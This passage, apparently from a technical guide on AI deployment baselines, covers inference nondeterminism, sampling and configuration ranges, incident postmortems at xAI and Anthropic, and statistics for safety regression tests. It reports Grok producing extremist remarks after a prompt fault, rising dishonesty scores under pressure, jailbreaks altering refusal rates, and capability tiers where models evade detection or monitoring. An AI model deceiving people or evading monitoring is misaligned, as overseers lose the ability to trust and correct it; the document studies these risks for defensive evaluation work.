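| Inference software and compiler | Routines round differently; bugs can drop or insert tokens | Hash of the software image; versions of engine, compiler and maths libraries; flags, including defaults |
| Accelerator type | Chips add and approximate numbers differently | Exact product, chips per copy of the model, how the software splits the model among them |
| Numerical precision | Coarser rounding changes more tokens | Format for weights, calculations, stored context and sampling |
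| Batching | The number of requests a chip handles together changes the order of additions | Maximum batch size, scheduling mode |
| Sampling defaults | They decide which tokens the software may pick, and how often | Temperature, top-p, other limits, the order in which the software applies them |
| Context limit | Text beyond the limit disappears, possibly with instructions in it | Limit, rule for what to cut, any separate long-context servers |
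| Reasoning effort | The model writes more or less reasoning before it answers | Default in each product, permitted levels, how much earlier reasoning the model receives |
| System prompt | Its instructions apply to every conversation | Template, the code that fills it, samples of the finished text |
| Tools | Descriptions and results enter the prompt; calls have effects outside the chat | Names, descriptions, versions, permissions, call limits |
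| Retrieval | Different passages enter the prompt | Rules for the index, tested snapshot |
| Routing | A request reaches another model or a differently configured server | Rules, fallbacks, a full entry for every destination |
| Input and output filters | Users get a refusal, or an answer that the filter used to block | Filter model, cut-off, order, what happens when the filter fails |

Sampling settings interact in ways that are easy to miss. Temperature *T* changes the probability *p* of each token to

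*p*′ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

so a low temperature favours the likeliest token, and at zero the software simply picks it. Top-p keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, and discards the rest. Suppose that, after a dangerous request, the invented model has a 90% chance of starting a refusal and a 10% chance of starting a harmful answer.

| Temperature | Top-p | Chance of a harmful start |
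|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 4% |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 19% |

The second row uses the settings from the EX70B-7 manifest. At a temperature of 0.7, the refusal's share rises to almost 96%, which is enough to reach the top-p threshold, so the software discards the harmful start. If a customer raises top-p to 0.99, the harmful start becomes possible again. The same happens with a new engine that applies top-p before temperature, because the refusal's share is then only 90% when top-p is applied. The sampling line in the manifest would be the same for both engines.

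Tools can affect an answer even if the model never calls them, since their descriptions take up space in the prompt and suggest things to do. If requests are routed, the safety results have to cover every model that might receive them, including the small one that takes over when the main one is busy. The filter entry needs to specify what happens when the filter fails, because a filter that times out can either block the message or let it through, and engineers who care about speed may choose to let it through without telling the safety team.

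### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

Even at temperature zero, where no random choice is left, the same prompt often gives different answers. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits rounds 1.00 + 0.004 to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

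The order of additions depends on the batch size, which is how many requests the server is handling at once. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. With one request, the software splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds the numbers one after another. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which users can't see or control.

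Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that a server computes exactly the same results if it receives exactly the same set of requests. It therefore considers mostly wrong the popular explanation that results vary because partial sums may finish in a random order on parallel hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, confirmed that results were repeatable for most of the models tested, but found true randomness in some compressed ones. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with one routine in the inference engine vLLM and unrepeatable results with the fallback routine. Turning off the first routine would therefore introduce randomness without changing the model.

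The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example where a model in one set-up assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another set-up, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one word differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the two answers can be very different.

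Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, but a harmful continuation could be just as rare. If one appeared in 0.8% of runs, a safety team would need to try the prompt about 370 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The team would also need to test under the varying load of a real service, since an idle server would probably give the same answer every time.

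Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores. They ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied most:

| Precision | Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 | Same, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits, the usual choice) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points |
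| FP16 (16 bits, finer rounding) | 5.74 points | 1.12 points |
| FP32 (32 bits) | 0 | 0.12 points |

The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three questions, because AIME'24 has only 30. Scores were much steadier on the larger MATH500 set, even though more than 90% of the answers in BF16 differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The two ordinary chat models varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. Reasoning models write long answers, which creates more chances for a near-tie between candidate tokens.

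Larger models behave similarly. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 70B, the same size as the invented model, at three levels of load. The text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16, but accuracy stayed between 94.6% and 94.9%. Rounding alone is therefore unlikely to change whether a model meets a safety threshold on an overall rate, unless the test set is small or the result is close to the limit. The answer to a single dangerous prompt is much less certain. These experiments covered mathematics, coding and a biography, so refusals may not vary by the same amount.

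Averaging repeated runs is a simple way to reduce the variation in scores between set-ups. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers from one reasoning model at a temperature of 0.7 and found that its AIME'24 score varied by 1.7 points between set-ups when they averaged 16 runs, and by 0.4 points when they averaged 64.

### Repeating an answer exactly

An investigator may need the exact answer that a user received, for instance to find out whether a harmful reply came from the approved model. Cankaya lists five things that make this possible:

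1. the exact chip model
2. the weights in the precision used for serving
3. how the software divides the model among chips
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom routines
5. the batch size at each step

The first four items rarely change and belong in the baseline anyway. The last goes in the service logs and takes one number per step, or a few more if the server reads new prompts and writes answers in the same step. The contents of other users' requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests, so the log doesn't need them. Two cards of the same chip model also gave identical results. The list doesn't cover random sampling, so the log also needs each request's seed.

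Cankaya also ranked the settings roughly by how much they shift the model's internal numbers. Precision had the largest effect, followed by the routine for attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones), the chip, and finally batch size and how the work is divided among chips. The effects of software upgrades were unpredictable. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for its chips, shifted the internal numbers by 1% to 5%, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the same kind of chip. Version numbers are therefore a poor guide to the size of a change, and someone has to compare the model's internal numbers before and after each upgrade.

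Logging the batch size is unnecessary if it can't affect the output. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property known as batch invariance, and all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new routines and 42 with an improved one.

Yuan and colleagues had proposed a different remedy a few months earlier. They store the weights in 16 bits and calculate in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and left at most 3.4% of answers different. After Thinking Machines Lab published its routines, vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, added batch-invariant modes. vLLM's mode is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* page. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs repeatable output can force its whole batch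 through the slow routines and cut throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it and redoing any part that fails. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% with batch-invariant routines. Their own system processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to one fixed size, which raised throughput by 15% to 324% over vLLM's mode. The padding is wasteful when few requests are active, so the method suits large test runs better than a quiet public service. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant routines for both training and serving, with overhead that its developers call minimal.

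The newest of these, Detent, from November 2026, comes close to removing the penalty. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the engine switches between routines as the batch changes. Detent holds constant the few values that determine which routine the engine uses. Tuned for each load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, against 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own modes. On the mathematics problems, it lost about 6% of throughput at full load. If the invented service rented 800 chips at $2 an hour each, it would pay about $14 million a year, and making up a 6% loss would add roughly $900,000.

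Zhao and colleagues and Xin and colleagues both limit their guarantees to one combination of hardware, software and number of chips. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that batch-invariant routines don't help when operators change how many GPUs share a model, as they often do to tune performance.

It seems better to run safety tests in the mode that the public service uses, repeat the most dangerous prompts many times, and log batch sizes for investigations. Using a batch-invariant mode for the tests and the normal mode for the public would make the tests repeatable, but they would miss the rare answers that varying load produces. A developer with the resources to use a batch-invariant mode for both should do so.

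### Failures at xAI and Anthropic

The table lists the failures in order. Neither company has published its internal baseline, so the last column is a judgement from outside.

| What changed | Time in service | Baseline entry absent or unenforced |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A few hours | Approval before a prompt goes live |
| Code upstream of Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | The code that assembles the prompt, and the finished text |
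| Routing of Claude requests, August 2025 | 30 days to the first fix | Which server type may take which request |
| Claude's TPU settings, August 2025 | 8 days | Approved runtime settings for each kind of chip |
| Claude's sampling code, August 2025 | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | Reason and test for an old workaround |
| Claude Code's default effort, March 2026 | 34 days | Acceptance margin for a new default |
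| Claude Code's reasoning history, March 2026 | 15 days | What history the model receives |
| Claude Code's prompt, April 2026 | 4 days | Full tests, per model, for a prompt edit |

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. When one user asked about a baseball player's salary, it replied with an explanation of the subject, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It had happened before. In February, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change after Grok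 briefly censored sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. xAI evidently had a rule about who could change the prompt, but the live system accepted changes that broke it.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review each change, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to IT-Online. Neither measure kept the next fault from reaching users. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code upstream of Grok reactivated a set of deprecated instructions, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones, and it made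 antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

A public prompt is of limited use if other code can add to it before it reaches the model. The baseline needs the rules for filling the template and an automatic check that searches the finished prompt for instructions the team has retired. xAI noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8 but disabled the chatbot only after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would be about three that afternoon. Restoring an approved earlier version of a prompt should take minutes.

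Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that were harder to see. One of them, starting on August 5, sent 0.8% of requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a much longer context limit, where the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change made this far more common, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. The router also tended to keep users on the same server, so some people repeatedly got bad answers while others noticed nothing.

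On August 25, a wrong setting on Google's TPU chips occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third fault began with a December 2024 workaround for a precision mismatch. Claude's software computed probabilities in 16 bits, but a default compiler flag allowed some steps to run in 32 bits. The steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped from the choices. In late August 2025, engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt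 could work once and fail the next time, and turning on a debugging tool could make the bug appear or disappear.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its usual checks were benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. These missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, which may barely change the final score. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of speed, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

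The baseline entry for a workaround should identify the fault it covers and include a test that fails when the workaround is removed, run at many batch sizes. If Anthropic had kept such a test, it might have exposed the second bug before release, though a bug whose behavior changes under debugging tools could probably go undetected in a test too.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes problems in a programming assistant built on the company's models. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API had none of these problems. A developer with several products therefore needs a deployed baseline for each.

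The first change came on March 4, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits, and it told users about the change. Users still complained, and most never switched back to high. Change control arguably worked here, except that nobody seems to have decided in advance how much loss of quality was acceptable.

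The change on March 26 was meant to save money by deleting old reasoning once from any session idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Most tests would not have included a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff who tried to reproduce it.

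On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no sign of harm. When engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt, and wants more staff to use the same version as the public.

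Anthropic's two accounts report worse answers but no dangerous ones, though the same faults could affect safety. A bug that discards the most likely token could discard the first word of a refusal, and tests too coarse to detect broken code might also miss a small increase in harmful answers.

### Allowed ranges for settings that change daily

Batch size can change many times a second, and customers choose their own temperature. Nobody can approve each value, so the baseline should fix the range within which a setting may move. For settings with no natural order, such as chip types, it should have a list of approved values instead. The entry for the invented service might look like this:

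```yaml
# INVENTED EXAMPLE. Part of as_deployed in EX70B-7.
allowed:
  batch_size:       {min: 1, max: 256}
  temperature:      {min: 0, max: 1.0, default: 0.7}
  top_p:            {min: 0.9, max: 1.0, default: 0.95}
  input_tokens:     {min: 1, max: 128000}
  reasoning_effort: {values: [low, medium, high], default: medium}
  chip_type:        {values: [ExampleChip-4]}
  safety_filter_cutoff: 0.5     # fixed, no range
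if_outside: reject the setting, keep the last approved one, alert the owner
```

The safety tests then have to cover the edges of the ranges as well as the defaults. Five settings with two ends each have 32 combinations, or 96,000 answers with the invented set of 3,000 prompts. Most faults of this kind probably need only one or two settings to be at an extreme, and six runs are enough to include every pair of ends:

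| Run | Batch size | Temperature | Top-p | Input | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | Short | Low |
| 2 | 256 | 0 | 0.9 | Near the limit | High |
| 3 | 256 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Short | High |
| 4 | 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Short | Low |
| 5 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Near the limit | Low |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | Near the limit | High |

One more run at the defaults brings the total to 21,000 answers. The same design works for up to ten settings without extra runs. Each run should meet the safety threshold separately, because a customer who sets the temperature to 1.0 gets the behaviour at 1.0, not the average across runs.

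Edge tests work best when behaviour changes steadily across a range. It doesn't change steadily with batch size, because engines switch routines at particular sizes, and Anthropic's sampling bug appeared only at some sizes. As a supplement, running 50 prompts at every batch size from 1 to 256 takes only 12,800 answers and would catch gross faults such as missing tokens, though not a small rise in harmful replies.

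If a service has several groups of servers, the team should test each group directly. Suppose misconfigured servers get 0.8% of the invented model's traffic, the same share as in the early weeks of Anthropic's routing fault. Suppose also that they give harmful answers to 10% of dangerous prompts instead of 0.1%. The overall rate would rise only to about 0.18%. If the team sent its 3,000 prompts through the normal router, about 24 would reach the bad servers and produce two or three extra harmful answers, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The same prompts sent straight to those servers would produce about 300 harmful answers.

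A range also needs a mechanism to enforce it. Detent has a small one that works out the legal values in advance, checks the conditions as requests arrive and stops with an error if one fails. Stopping is reasonable for a test system, but a public service would do better to fall back on the last approved setting, as long as someone has tested that fallback.

Narrow ranges reduce speed. Xin and colleagues found that serving one kind of traffic with the same values at every load took only 1% to 3% longer than serving it with values tuned for each load. But long documents took up to 4.17 times as long with values tuned for short chats. An operator facing that slowdown will want to widen the range until it excludes nothing. Approving two or three narrow configurations, one for each kind of traffic, keeps most of the speed and gives the safety team a definite set of configurations to test.

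## Safety evaluations and their thresholds

A safety threshold applies to one particular test, run under particular conditions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) allowed the company to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the version of Grok that reasons before it answers complied with 7% of the requests in a refusal test. Those requests violate xAI's safety policy in general, while the limit applies to a separate set of questions, so the 7% doesn't show whether the model met the limit. The refusal test's result also changed with the conditions, dropping to 2% when testers added a jailbreak to the requests.

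### How far the procedure moves a score

The most thorough evidence comes from cybersecurity. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight public benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. They describe a score as the result of five nested steps:

score = aggregate(grade(run the model(write the prompts(choose the questions))))

For each benchmark, they reconstructed the procedure once from its documentation and once from its released code, and noted where the two differed. Then they changed one setting at a time where they could. If a setting, such as the rule for finding the answer in the text, applied after the model had answered, they reused the stored answers, which isolated that setting's effect exactly. If it applied earlier, they had to generate new answers.

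They found 15 recurring faults, some of them enormous:

| What differed | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation stopped at the first line break, while the model was still reasoning | Qwen3.6 | 0% | 85.9% |
| Answer limit of 5 tokens, which the server rejected | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Exact match or match on the first characters, for the same answers | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
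| Unreadable answers counted as wrong or left out of the total | Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Sampling settings in the paper or in the released code | Primus-Merged | 17.2% | 57.2% |

GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% without answering any questions, because the scoring program matched a few letters in the server's error messages. Gemma-4 scored 100% because only two of its 1,000 answers were readable and both were correct. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks through one standard procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. An outsider could not have prevented this by reading the documentation carefully, because it left out 36 of the 72 settings and differed from the released code on another eight.

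The largest shifts are mostly breakdowns that affected one model, and a competent tester would investigate if a strong model scored zero. Typical effects were smaller. Among the affected models, the choice of rule for finding the answer moved scores by a median of 1.3 points, and prompting style moved them by 7. Even 1.3 points is more than twice the half-point margin that a developer might allow between versions. The audit covered knowledge and analysis questions, so the size of these effects on refusal tests is unknown.

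Errors of this kind are especially risky in safety work because many of them make a model look safer. A team that accepted GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% would have concluded that the model had almost no knowledge of cybersecurity. In a refusal test, an empty answer usually counts as harmless. Suppose a token limit leaves 400 of the invented model's 2,000 answers empty, and the grader flags 20 of the other 1,600. The violation rate is 1% of all prompts but 1.25% of the non-empty answers. The entry should therefore state how to count invalid answers and how many of them invalidate the run.

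When the grader is itself a language model, changing its version can also shift evaluation results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that score essays. All five version changes altered how strictly the model graded. Most also altered its agreement with the reference scores, which the researchers had not expected. In one case, agreement fell by roughly 0.09 to 0.13 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The study tested essay scoring rather than the grading of responses to dangerous requests, but a developer who replaces a safety grader has no reason to expect a smaller effect.

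### The full entry

Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers publish a "pipeline card" for every scored task, listing the questions, prompts, model settings, extraction and scoring rules, and known weak points. The results of each run go in a separate record that links to the card. This format suits a baseline well, though a baseline should also record the decision that depends on the score. The two entries below are for the invented 70-billion-parameter model, and all their values are made up.

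| Field | Hacking ability | Content policy |
|---|---|---|
| Item set | 60 tasks, version 4, with hash | 2,000 prompts, version 3, with hash |
| Harness | Version 17, with hash | Version 17, with hash |
| Prompts | Agent instructions, version 8 | The service's own system prompt, version 22 |
| Tools | Command line, browser, code scanner | None |
| Compute per task | 5 million tokens or 8 hours per attempt | 4,000 tokens |
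| Elicitation effort | Refusals trained away; two engineers tune prompts for two weeks | None; deployed settings |
| Grader | Program that checks for a hidden code, version 2 | judge-3, instructions version 6; people check 100 answers |
| Scoring rule | Solved if any of 10 attempts succeeds | Violation if the grader flags it; over 2% invalid answers voids the run |
| Sample size | 60 tasks, 10 attempts each | 2,000 prompts, one answer each |
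| Threshold | 12 tasks solved | 2% violations |
| Acceptance margin | None | 0.5 points against the last version, 1 point against a fixed reference |
| Decision | Hold the release until stronger safeguards are approved | Block the release |
| Owner | Head of cyber testing | Safety lead |

Elicitation effort is the work testers do to get a model's best performance, and it can matter as much as the model itself. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If a report records only "failed the task", readers can't tell whether the model had one attempt or ten. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, since people keep finding better tools and prompts. An entry that rules out a dangerous ability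 should therefore include the test date and the amount of elicitation effort.

The sample size also limits how much a developer can rely on a threshold. If the model solves 11 of the 60 hacking tasks, it falls one short of the threshold, but given the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 30%. The developer can set the threshold well below the level it worries about, or write more tasks. The two approaches work well together, because good hacking tasks are too expensive for a developer to write 2,000 of them.

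### What different thresholds are for

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, distinguishes capability thresholds from deployment thresholds. A capability threshold marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without extra safeguards. A deployment threshold determines whether the model is acceptable once those safeguards are in place. For change control, a developer also needs a limit on how much worse a new version may be than an older one.

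| Threshold | What testers measure | Conditions | If the model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do at its best | Filters off, refusals removed, generous tools | The developer adds safeguards or holds the release |
| Safeguard | How often protections fail | The complete service, under attack | The developer fixes the protections first |
| Regression limit | Change from an earlier version | The same for both versions | The developer blocks or investigates the new version |

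Whether testers should leave refusals on depends on what they are measuring. In a hacking test, a low score with refusals on may show only that the model declined to try. A safeguard test needs refusals on because it is meant to test the service people use.

A model can stay under a fixed limit and still get noticeably worse. xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. The rate rose from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. The new model met the limit, but a regression limit of 5 points between versions would have blocked its release or at least required an explanation.

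Newer models are not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. Two of the increases, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, were clearly larger than sampling noise. With only 40 scenarios, the comparison could easily have missed smaller increases.

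Developers' published frameworks deal mostly with capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is built around levels of capability that call for mitigation. OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28, sets three tiers in each of these areas:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help similar to public resources, or material help with known methods | Little advantage over public information, or minor help for experts | Reliable on multi-step tasks but below experts; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
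| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably protected targets | Meaningful help for novices in making known threats | Equal to an expert on long tasks; can reliably evade detection |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | Lets experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle with lab equipment unaided | Better than top experts; monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion |

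OpenAI calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those on AI self-improvement, and has not yet set tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties decisions to two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, it requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them.

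The tiers describe abilities, and OpenAI assesses whether a model has reached them partly through tests with performance levels set in advance. It does not publish those levels in the framework. Reaching one of these levels suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, and OpenAI then makes "a holistic judgment" that also considers expert testing and how sound the evaluations were.

### Fixed numbers and overall judgment

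Most developers rely more on judgment than on numerical benchmarks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found that only xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, put heavy emphasis on such benchmarks. xAI's experience supports arguments both for and against relying on them.

In 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, far above the company's own limit of 50%. The company said the result was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for programming rather than as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit had no exception for particular uses. The critic could identify the breach because the limit was a public number. The post also calls such limits nearly meaningless as evidence of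 safety, which is fair too, because a model that lies under pressure 49% of the time is hardly more trustworthy than one that lies 51% of the time.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since June 30, no longer contains either limit. It refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". That may lead to better decisions than a limit of 50% on one benchmark, but outsiders would find it very hard to show that xAI had broken the new rule.

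Anthropic has given the most detailed reasons for moving away from fixed tests. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because they could miss emerging risks or be overly conservative, and because its most accurate tests changed often. The current policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risk is low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment of this year's rewrite from the research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

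Fixed numbers have an advantage over judgment because people choose them before they know the result. After months of work on a model, a team can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a slightly bad score. A number also gives an auditor something to check. The disadvantages of fixed numbers are most serious for capability tests, which are imperfect stand-ins for a real attack and go out of date quickly. They are less serious for regression tests, where the team runs the same test on two similar models and mainly wants to know whether anything got worse.

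It seems sensible to use fixed thresholds to decide whether a model passes regression and safeguard tests, and to use a fixed threshold on a capability test to trigger a wider review. Reviewers should be free to be stricter than the threshold. OpenAI, for instance, has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Being more lenient than the threshold should require a written exception from someone outside the release team. This will sometimes delay a harmless model, and a developer that finds the delays intolerable should improve the test rather than ignore its results.

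### How many prompts a regression test needs

Suppose the old and new versions of the invented model each violate the content policy on 20 of 2,000 prompts, or 1%, and each version had its own independent set of prompts. The acceptance margin is 0.5 points. The observed difference is zero, but another draw of prompts could have given different counts. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true worsening is

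bound = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + 1.645 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new violation rates and *n* is the number of prompts per version. With both rates at 1% and 2,000 prompts per version, the result is 1.645 × √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) = 0.0052, or 0.52 percentage points. This exceeds the margin, so the new version fails even though it had the same violation rate as the old one.

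The test is simply too small. With 2,000 prompts per version, a model that is truly no worse would pass a little less than half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing (a power of 80%), the team needs

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *m* is the margin. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.005, this comes to about 4,900 prompts per version. Halving the margin would quadruple the number.

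Giving both versions the same prompts is cheaper, because difficult prompts then affect both scores equally. Only the prompts on which the verdict changes contribute to the uncertainty. Let *b* be the number of prompts on which only the new version violates the policy, *c* the number on which only the old one does, *Δ* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* the observed worsening, and *d* = (*b* + *c*)/*n* the share of changed verdicts. *RADE* (2026) proposes a similar share, counted over outcomes such as answering or abstaining, as a measure of drift after every update. The bound is

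bound = *Δ* + 1.645 × √[(*d* − *Δ*²)/*n*]

Suppose both versions violate the policy on the same 12 prompts, and each also violates it on eight prompts where the other doesn't. Then their verdicts differ on 16 of the 2,000 prompts, so *d* is 0.8%. The bound is 1.645 × √(0.008 / 2,000), or about 0.33 points, and the new version passes. With *d* in place of 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula for sample size, about 2,000 shared prompts are enough for 80% power.

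| Design | Prompts | Bound if no difference appears | Within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 2,000 per version | 0.52 points | No |
| Separate prompts | 4,900 per version | 0.33 points | Yes |
| Same prompts, 0.8% of verdicts differ | 2,000 | 0.33 points | Yes |

Some of the changed verdicts may come from random sampling rather than from the new version. The team can find out how many by running the old version twice on the same prompts.

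A common mistake is to look for a significant difference and, if none appears, declare the new version as safe as the old one. For shared prompts, the usual test is McNemar's, which *Scam2Prompt* (2025) uses to compare how often models produce malicious output:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If 11 verdicts got worse and five got better, χ² is 36/16 = 2.25, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the observed worsening is 0.3 points and its upper bound is 0.63, so the version fails the acceptance margin. A small test can easily find no significant difference, whereas an acceptance margin requires the developer to collect enough data to pass.

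These formulas are approximations, and with only 16 changed verdicts they are rough. Methods can disagree near a limit, so the team should name an exact method in the entry before it sees the results. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model had an interval just above zero, which suggests a real difference, but an exact test gave a p-value of 0.0535, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

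The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent. If the 2,000 prompts are 400 requests in five wordings each, and verdicts on the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The bound for separate prompts then grows from 0.52 to 0.90 points. Adding paraphrases to a test set therefore provides much less evidence than adding the same number of new requests.

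Developers usually run many tests, which raises the chance that an unchanged version will fail at least one. If a new version has to pass ten independent tests, each with 80% power, an unchanged version will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. Engineers would soon stop taking failures seriously. To raise that figure to 80%, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 10,600 separate prompts per version or 4,300 shared ones. It may be better to combine small categories into a few large tests and keep separate limits only for the most severe harms.

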